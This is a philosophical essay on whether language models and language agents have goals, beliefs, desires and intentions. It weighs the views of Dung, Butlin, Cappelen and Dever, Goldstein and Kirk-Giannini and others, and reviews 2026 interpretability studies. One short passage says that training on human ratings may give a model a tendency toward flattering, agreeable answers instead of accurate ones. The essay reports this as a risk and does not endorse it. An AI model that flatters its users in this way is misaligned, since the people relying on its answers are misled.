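Dung regards language models as tools. ChatGPT does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, so it lacks minimal autonomy. On its own it produces only text, so it lacks minimal efficacy. A chatbot that retains nothing between conversations also has very limited ability to plan over long periods.

Some language-model systems can now do much more. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that, according to Fortune's "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse..." (December 2026), can proactively browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. The last column of the table applies Dung's account to Dots, but none of the scores in it are Dung's. In the other columns, an asterisk marks a score that Dung doesn't give but that seems to follow from the account.

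| Dimension | Base model | ChatGPT as Dung described it | A Dot in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: predicting text accurately | Minimal* | At least minimal |
| Autonomy | None: needs a prompt | None: needs a prompt | At least minimal |
| Efficacy | None: produces only text | None: produces only text | Low or high, depending on supervision |
| Planning | None* | Very limited if nothing carries over between conversations | Probably some |
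| Intentionality | No score | No score | Open |

Systems like this no longer score zero for autonomy and efficacy. A user still has to set up a Dot and connect the accounts, but Dung counts the program inside a video game as autonomous even though someone has to launch the game. Planning is harder to judge from the outside. A system that completes a purchase may have learned to take the early steps either because they make the later ones possible or because people in its training data take them in that order.

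A model can gain autonomy and efficacy entirely from the software around it. A developer can add a timer that starts an unchanged network and connect the network to an email account. If thinking required autonomy or efficacy, the developer could make the model start thinking by connecting it and stop by logging it out. This is hard to believe, which counts against any version of the action claim that requires actual effects on the world. People with locked-in syndrome also count against it, since they clearly think.

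### Does a base model seek anything?

Dung says that the best way to predict what a complex base model will do is to assume that its goal is to predict text accurately. If so, base models have a goal and are agents in the minimal sense, and the premise that language models have no goals is false.

Dung's treatment of pocket calculators makes this doubtful. Dung excludes them because there are no states that they continuously seek out or maintain, even though someone who knows nothing about a calculator's circuits can predict that 7 × 8 will bring up 56 by describing it as having the goal of calculating correctly. A base model with fixed weights doesn't seem to seek out or maintain any state either. If someone inserts spelling mistakes into the text, the model doesn't work to remove them, and may well produce more, because more mistakes are now likely.

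The training process does keep prediction error down. If an engineer scrambled some of the weights halfway through, further training would reduce the error again. But the training algorithm makes this correction, and it stops when training stops.

A weather-forecasting program is hard to predict without assuming that it forecasts well, yet it has no goals. So it wouldn't help Dung to reply that language models are too complicated to predict without mentioning goals, whereas knowing arithmetic is enough to predict a calculator. Dung's reason for excluding calculators therefore also implies that a base model shouldn't count as goal-directed. Butlin reaches the same conclusion from the way base models learn.

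Dung and Butlin would still disagree about the supervised copy of the Q-learner. If an engineer moved the copy to another position that its training covered, it would head for the large reward from there, so it has a minimal goal on Dung's account. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because it never learned from the consequences of its actions.

Dung argues for neutrality about origins: an account of agency shouldn't rule out machines or groups before anyone has examined them. This doesn't settle the question, because Butlin's account meets that condition. He requires a history of learning, not of evolution, and many of his agents are machines. Dung's own account isn't completely neutral either. It counts sensitivity to instrumental value as planning only if a system has learned it, so Swampman, who has no history of learning, would score zero for planning even while working out how to reach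 dry land.

Dung requires learning on the grounds that planning contributes to agency only in a flexible system. But flexibility is a present ability, and Swampman has it if he can learn from his next mistake. If Dung required the ability to learn rather than past learning, no part of the account would depend on a system's origins, and the disagreement with Butlin would be much sharper.

### Beliefs and the motives they combine with

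A system that acts for reasons in Dung's sense needs beliefs. Dung takes the conditions for belief from Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*. A believer must have informational states that:

- are sufficiently separate from its motivational states, and can combine with one another and with different motivational states;
- have some internal structure, typically with parts that represent objects, properties or substances;
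- come with abilities to register new information, to group it by object or situation, and to adjust to new evidence.

The first condition separates beliefs from states that lead to only one response. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they smell oleic acid, so we can predict what an ant will do if we know it has registered the smell. A piping plover can learn which people are harmless, but when it identifies a predator approaching its nest, its only response is to pretend its wing is broken. By contrast, we can't predict what a person will do just from their belief that the sun is shining. They may go to the beach to get a tan, or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) describes similar flexibility in birds that hide food. When hungry, they first look for the worms they prefer, but if enough time has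 passed for the worms to spoil, they go to their hidden peanuts instead.

The condition seems to make belief depend on motivation. If a belief has to combine with different motives, a being that wants nothing has no beliefs, as the functional argument concludes. Requiring only that the state *would* combine with motives if the being had any may not avoid this, because giving a being its first motive may turn it into an agent, which Strawson's rule about dispositions excludes.

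Judging by the examples, the condition seems meant to show that a belief is not tied to a particular action. A state could also show this by contributing to many different inferences, even if the being wanted nothing. Starzak and Newen were writing about animals, which do want things, so they did not need to consider a believer without motives.

Harry's case shows how a base model might count as having beliefs. If a story mentions that the sun is shining and that Harry wants a tan, a capable model will probably continue it with a trip to the beach. If Harry is afraid of skin cancer, it will probably keep him indoors. In both cases the model combines information about the weather with information about Harry's wishes. Starzak and Newen describe motivational states as having the function of ranking ways the world could be, and representing Harry's ranking doesn't give the model one of its own.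 But denying that the model has beliefs for this reason alone would again build the conclusion into the definition of belief.

Dung's use of these conditions also means that goals and beliefs need different kinds of evidence. Dung follows Dennett on minimal goals, so a system has them if it is useful to attribute them to it. Starzak and Newen are realists who distinguish their view from Dennett's. On their view, attributing a belief to a system could be useful even if the system doesn't have that belief.

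### From language to intention, and back

Other philosophers try to settle whether language models have beliefs and intentions by considering what using language requires. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions such as "What is the capital of France?" They argue that answering a question is a speech act, and therefore an action. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has the goal of carrying them out. Reliable answers also show knowledge, and whatever knows something believes it. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

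The argument leaves open whether these links hold by definition, as a functionalist would claim some of them do. It needs only the weaker claim that each step is a reasonable inference, in the way that seeing someone act is strong evidence of an intention. This makes the argument easier to accept, but it also means that evidence about how a model works could outweigh it.

Cappelen and Dever add that a model gets its aims from training, which keeps the weights that score well. Butlin's standard for having a goal requires more than this, since AlexNet was trained in the same kind of way and doesn't meet the standard.

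Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also link language to intention, but they reason in the opposite direction. They imagine Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, so her intention must help to determine what "bat" means. More generally, any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and something about the speaker has to determine which conventions apply. The intention can be implicit, as long as Sita's thought about the animal explains why she uses the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even implicit intentions of this kind, so their outputs mean nothing, and readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker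 produced them.

They say that if a model has any implicit intention, it is to predict the missing token. This is close to the goal that Dung attributes to base models, but it doesn't help Cappelen and Dever, because intending to predict the word "bat" is different from intending to talk about a bat.

One of their reasons for denying models the right intentions is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, for every kind of bat. This is true of the vector that enters the network, but Millière and Buckner explain that a transformer then refines each vector, layer by layer, according to the context, so the model's internal states can differ between a bat in a cave and a bat in a cricket match.

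Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. If a community spoke a language with the same grammar and word statistics as English but completely different meanings, a model trained on its texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so the outputs don't seem sensitive to meaning. Externalists, who hold that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's mind, can reply that the same output could mean different things in the two communities because the words have different histories. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a speaker who borrows a word's reference must intend to use the word as others do, so the dispute is again about intentions.

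Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, doubt that chatbots have intentions to communicate, but hold that chatbots' sentences are meaningful because meaning doesn't require such intentions. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" and so use the word "bat" unintentionally. A doctor may point to a room and say that "she" needs her medication, unaware that two patients have swapped rooms. A nurse who gives the medication to the patient now in that room has followed the instruction. On Stone and Stojnić's view, which word someone has used depends on the mechanism that selected it and on the history that connects it to earlier uses.

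These examples show that what words mean can differ from what the speaker intended. They don't show that words can have meaning without any intention behind them, because the doctor and the person who said "bat" were both trying to communicate. Stone and Stojnić need their claims about mechanism and history to support that further step. If they do, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's inference fails, because outputs produced without intentions could still have meaning.

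Cappelen and Dever's argument would also face a problem. They think that users' judgements over billions of conversations deserve more weight than any theory of meaning. But users can observe only that ChatGPT produces relevant and often true sentences. If a system can do that without performing a speech act, users who call those sentences answers are already assuming that ChatGPT has acted.

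## Do today's chatbots and language agents pursue goals or want anything?

Butlin argues that base models are not agents, because their training gives them no chance to learn from the consequences of their outputs. This reason doesn't apply to the models people use, because developers further train those with rewards. During tuning on human feedback, a chatbot writes a whole reply before it receives a reward, and each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next. Training can therefore reinforce an early token for what it makes possible later in the reply.

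Suppose a model answers a certain kind of sum by working through the steps 20% of the time and by guessing the other 80%. Working gives the right answer 90% of the time and guessing 30%, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. A common training method makes the tokens in a reply more likely if its reward was above this average and less likely if it was below. Replies that start with working earn 0.48 more than the average, on average, and guesses earn 0.12 less, so the model gradually comes to work through the steps, even though its opening words earn no reward themselves. Next-token training on texts with the same mixture would have kept the proportion at 20%.

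In 2022, Butlin accepted a similar kind of learning as enough for agency. In Monte Carlo control, a form of reinforcement learning, a system plays many episodes to the end, records the total reward that followed each action, and learns to favour the actions with the highest average reward. It doesn't need to represent which situations its actions lead to, but those situations affect what it learns because they affect the reward. Butlin also mentioned InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human judgements, but didn't say whether it was an agent.

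Rewarded episodes have since become longer. Millière and Buckner explain that a further stage of post-training teaches the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers also reward models for finishing tasks with many steps, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. These tasks matter because Butlin requires an agent to interact with an environment. While a chatbot writes a single reply, its input changes only by the text it adds. A model that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message receives input that depends on its output but that it didn't write.

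Training can favour a reasoning step because it leads to reward, even if that step is not a good reason for the next one. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether a model's written reasoning is valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is right. Models can even do better after training on invalid or nonsensical chains of reasoning. So reward may make a model sensitive to instrumental value without making it act for reasons.

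### Butlin's verdicts on four kinds of system

Butlin returned to the subject in *The Agency in Language Agents* (2025). A language agent is a language model connected to memory, tools or a control loop so that it can act over many steps. The abstract, on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, begins with the worry that these systems may not be agents because they choose their outputs by querying a language model.

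Butlin still requires learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, and counts a system as an agent if this sensitivity can explain some of its outputs. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin reaches these verdicts:

- A language model without further tuning is a borderline case. It depends on whether the model learns systematically enough from what is in its prompt.
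- A chatbot tuned on human feedback is an agent in a limited way. Training rewards each reply separately, so the chatbot learns to choose tokens for the sake of the reply, but not replies for the sake of the conversation.
- The "generative agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023 are agents.
- Reflexion, a design in which a language agent evaluates its own attempts, is clearly an agent.

Millière and Buckner likewise report that many systems arguably meet Butlin's standard, particularly those with tuning on human preferences or with memory and reflection.

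Park and colleagues put 25 characters in a small virtual town. At each step, software gives a language model a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories, and asks what the character should do next. The software carries out the answer and stores what the character then observes. Periodically, the model also draws general conclusions from recent memories, which the software stores too. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others, gathered suggestions and coordinated the event. In Reflexion, the system writes down what went wrong with an attempt and reads the note before trying again.

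Both designs change the stored text but not the language model's weights, so the system as a whole can learn even though the network inside it doesn't. The same idea explains why Butlin's view of base models has softened. In 2022 he ruled them out because of how developers train them, but he now leaves room for learning while a model processes its prompt. A base model given a record of someone's failed attempts at a puzzle may continue it with a better attempt. That attempt alone wouldn't show whether the model had worked out which moves lead to success or had only learned that such records usually end in success.

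### Having a goal without wanting anything

Butlin argues that an agent can have goals and represent them without having desires. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has a state that, together with his beliefs, causes him to turn on radios. Radioman isn't hoping to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. His urge is unconnected to anything else he cares about, and it doesn't seem to give him any reason to turn on a radio. Butlin concludes that a state can combine with beliefs to produce action without being a desire.

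The functional argument defines wanting something as being disposed to bring it about, and by that definition Radioman wants radios to be on. If Butlin is right that he doesn't, the definition is wrong, but a weaker form of the argument may still hold. Radioman turns on only the radios he believes are off, so his urge helps to show what he believes, just as a desire would. The argument would then show at most that a thinker needs goals, and a language agent that wanted nothing could still have beliefs.

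One of two conditions Butlin adds for desire is that the system uses its goals in practical reasoning, so that its method of choosing actions succeeds or fails depending on whether the actions serve those goals. It is uncertain whether language agents meet this condition, because the model inside them first learned to predict text. Suppose a prompt describes a student who wants to pass tomorrow's exam and is invited to a party tonight. Going to the party may be a good prediction of what the student does, but choosing it would be a mistake in practical reasoning. Butlin treats it as an empirical question whether models have also acquired the function of responding to a stated goal with outputs that serve it. Rewarding models for completing tasks seems well suited to producing this function, because outputs that are typical of people but don't help with the task earn no reward.

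The other condition concerns how a system acquires its goals. Human desires develop through processes that tend to make them fit together. The desires share a basis in reward, frustration pushes people to revise conflicting aims, and people can reflect on what they want and endorse or repress it. Someone who wants to be a surgeon but can't bear the sight of blood will probably either give up the ambition or get used to blood. Park and colleagues' characters don't acquire goals this way. Designers set their goals, and the characters can reflect on their memories but not on those goals. Millière and Buckner say that designers specify the goals of most other language agents too.

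The Radioman example supports this condition only in part. His urge seems odd because it is unconnected to his other concerns, which is a fact about his present rather than his past. If a blow to the head had given him a love of radio, and he now planned his evenings around it and would be sorry to lose it, most people would say he wanted to listen. So the example suggests that a desire has to be integrated with a person's other concerns, but not that the integration has to come from learning.

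A hungry newborn also seems to want food without having the right history. Butlin has an answer, since *Why Hunger Is Not a Desire* (2017) sharply distinguishes desires from basic drives such as the drive for food. But this makes "desire" narrower than the everyday word, so showing that a system has no desires in the narrow sense wouldn't show that it wants nothing at all.

It also matters which system is supposed to have the desire. The goal "Plan a party" is a line in a character's file. The model that reads the file may have gone through post-training, in which a reward signal shaped many of its tendencies together. The model's tendency to be helpful may therefore come closer to meeting Butlin's condition than the character's goal. A paper listed on Butlin's PhilPeople page discusses which of the entities associated with a language model, if any, are minds. The candidates include a running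 instance of the model and a persona combined with either the model or an instance.

Butlin's chapter *Desire in AI* considers arguments for and against the view that various AI systems have desires. According to the abstract, many of these systems arguably pursue goals, and many learn by reinforcement, which resembles the learning associated with human and animal desires. The chapter also uses AI to test proposed conditions for desire. For example, if the conditions implied that the simple Q-learner wanted something, anyone who found this absurd would have a reason to tighten the conditions.

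### The case that language agents already have desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, ask when an AI system would have wellbeing. They begin with its mental life, because all major theories hold that how well off someone is depends partly on their mental life. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, they describe language agents as pursuing goals that people specify in ordinary language and can read in the system's files. They don't defend a single theory of mind. As *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* sets out their case, they argue that language agents have beliefs and desires on most leading theories:

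- On representationalism, beliefs and desires are meaningful inner states that cause behaviour. A language agent has English sentences in its memory that do this.
- On dispositionalism, which includes Stalnaker's view, having a belief or desire is a matter of having the right dispositions, and language agents have them.
- On interpretationism, language agents qualify because their behaviour makes sense as rational in the light of certain beliefs and desires.
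- On David Lewis's functionalism, a desire is whatever state plays the role that everyday psychology gives to desires, and states of language agents play it.

Both sides accept that the generative agents are agents and represent their goals. They disagree about what else is required for a goal to count as a desire. Radioman is a problem for any theory on which a desire is just a state that combines with beliefs to cause action. If several of the theories share this fault, their agreement about language agents is weaker evidence than it seems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that Radioman does want the radios on, even if the desire is pointless. They also insist that anyone who adds a condition should have a reason for it other than that it excludes machines.

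Some philosophers distinguish ordinary desires from "genuine" ones, so that satisfying a compulsion doesn't count as making a person better off. Radioman might then have a desire, but not a genuine one. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* presents two theories of genuine desire, and both suggest that AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all.

A puppet can move as if it wanted things, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also need to restrict what counts as having mental states. They propose that something has no mental states if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This excludes puppets, fictional characters and Microsoft. They think it does not exclude language agents, because no designer has beliefs about each particular output.

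But the language model might be the puppeteer. In Park and colleagues' town, the same model decides what all 25 agents do. If it has beliefs about what each agent will do next, the agents look more like characters in its story than separate thinkers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the model is part of each agent, as a brain is part of a person. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the 25 agents share one model and people don't share a brain.

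### Whether a model's states are about the world

A similar dispute concerns what a model's internal states represent. According to Millière and Buckner, naturalistic theories broadly agree that a state represents something only if it carries information about it and the system uses that information. These requirements don't explain how a state can be wrong. If flies usually trigger a state in a frog's brain but bees sometimes do, the state might represent flies and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "fly or bee" and be right each time. The usual solution is that selection or learning gave the state the function of detecting flies, so it is wrong when a bee triggers it.

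Next-token prediction doesn't seem to give a model's states functions of this kind, as Butlin argued in 2021. If every training text called Lyon the capital of France, training would favour a state that led the model to write "Lyon", even though the capital would still be Paris. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2025) reply that post-training can supply such functions. When a model is tuned on human preferences, internal states survive partly because they help produce outputs that meet standards such as factual accuracy. More tentatively, they suggest that next-token training alone can supply these functions in formal domains such as board games.

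Human evaluators can reward only what they believe to be true, and they may also reward what they like to hear. Training on their scores could therefore give a state in the model the function of producing agreeable answers. Rewards based on whether a program works or a calculation is correct avoid this problem more easily, but they cover fewer subjects.

Mollo and Millière's reply requires less from training than agency does. For a state to acquire the function of representing France's capital, training has to favour outputs because they are accurate, but it doesn't have to reward them for what they lead to over an episode. If developers trained a model on separate answers that they had checked for accuracy, its states could represent the world by Mollo and Millière's reasoning, although the model would have no goals by Butlin's 2022 account.

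### Evidence from inside the models

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues looked for goals in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a post-trained programming model. They gave it 253 prompts, each listing two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they looked for an internal state that appears before the action, allows different means of achieving the goal, and lasts while the action continues.

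They found such a state in 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. By decoding these heads' activity, they could describe the next sub-task about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time three tokens before it began. When they copied the activity from that later point into the model while it processed a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation there about 87% of the time.

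The model seems to keep re-reading the task and comparing it with what it has written so far. It doesn't hold a goal continuously, because a transformer cannot carry a single state forward through a long text. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 attention heads read in the task description, the model switched to the corresponding new sub-task about 94% of the time. They conclude that the model has goals if that requires only an explicit representation whenever a goal causes behaviour, but not if it requires one representation throughout. The first account seems more plausible, because a person with severe memory loss who works from a checklist is still pursuing a goal.

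This supports the claim that models represent goals, which Butlin already accepts. It is weaker evidence of practical reasoning, because the prompt listed the steps and the model only had to find the next one. It doesn't bear on Butlin's condition about acquiring desires, since the goals came from the prompt. The models also didn't reliably keep to a sub-goal when they met unexpected obstacles, which matters for whether they have minimal goal-directedness in Dung's sense.

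Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied whether a model chooses steps as means to an end. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked its way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The model therefore usually collected the key only when it was useful, which is some evidence of practical reasoning. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model was also drawn to the key because keys are often important in games.

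They also, in effect, tested Stalnaker's definition of belief, on which a believer acts in ways that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity, then checked whether moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on this map. On average, 57.9% would have been, though some of these matches could be luck, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal in an open grid. Overall, the model's moves fitted the map less well than they fitted the real grid. The moves also didn't change when the researchers altered the activity one layer at a time, at the kind of position where they had read the map. It is therefore uncertain whether the map guides the model's moves.

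Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) provide better causal evidence in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B questions with competing answers, for example by suggesting that the capital of France is New York. While the model reasoned, they measured how easily they could decode each answer from its internal activity. When they strengthened the answer the model hadn't chosen, its final preference moved in the expected direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% by chance. A case counted if the model leaned further in that direction, even if its answer didn't change.

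This shows that the states guide what the model produces, which is part of what a belief does. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues count as a belief any representation of a concept that emerges in response to the input. Their definition doesn't distinguish believing something from merely considering it, since someone who considers New York only to reject it also has New York in mind. They also treat every final answer as an action, so the study doesn't help decide whether the model is an agent or wants anything.

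Another of their experiments is relevant to the claim that thinkers must control their own thinking. They showed each model 30 questions, each labeled low, medium or high for how strongly the model's internal activity had encoded one of the answers. The model then had to label new questions without being told what the labels meant. Gemma was right 39% to 48% of the time and Llama 34% to 54%, compared with 33% by chance. On factual questions, strengthening the false answer inside Gemma raised the share of "high" labels for that answer from 17% to 47%, so its labels depended partly on its internal state. This is evidence of monitoring, but a thinker in control of its thinking would also revise its beliefs because of what it noticed, which the experiment didn't test.
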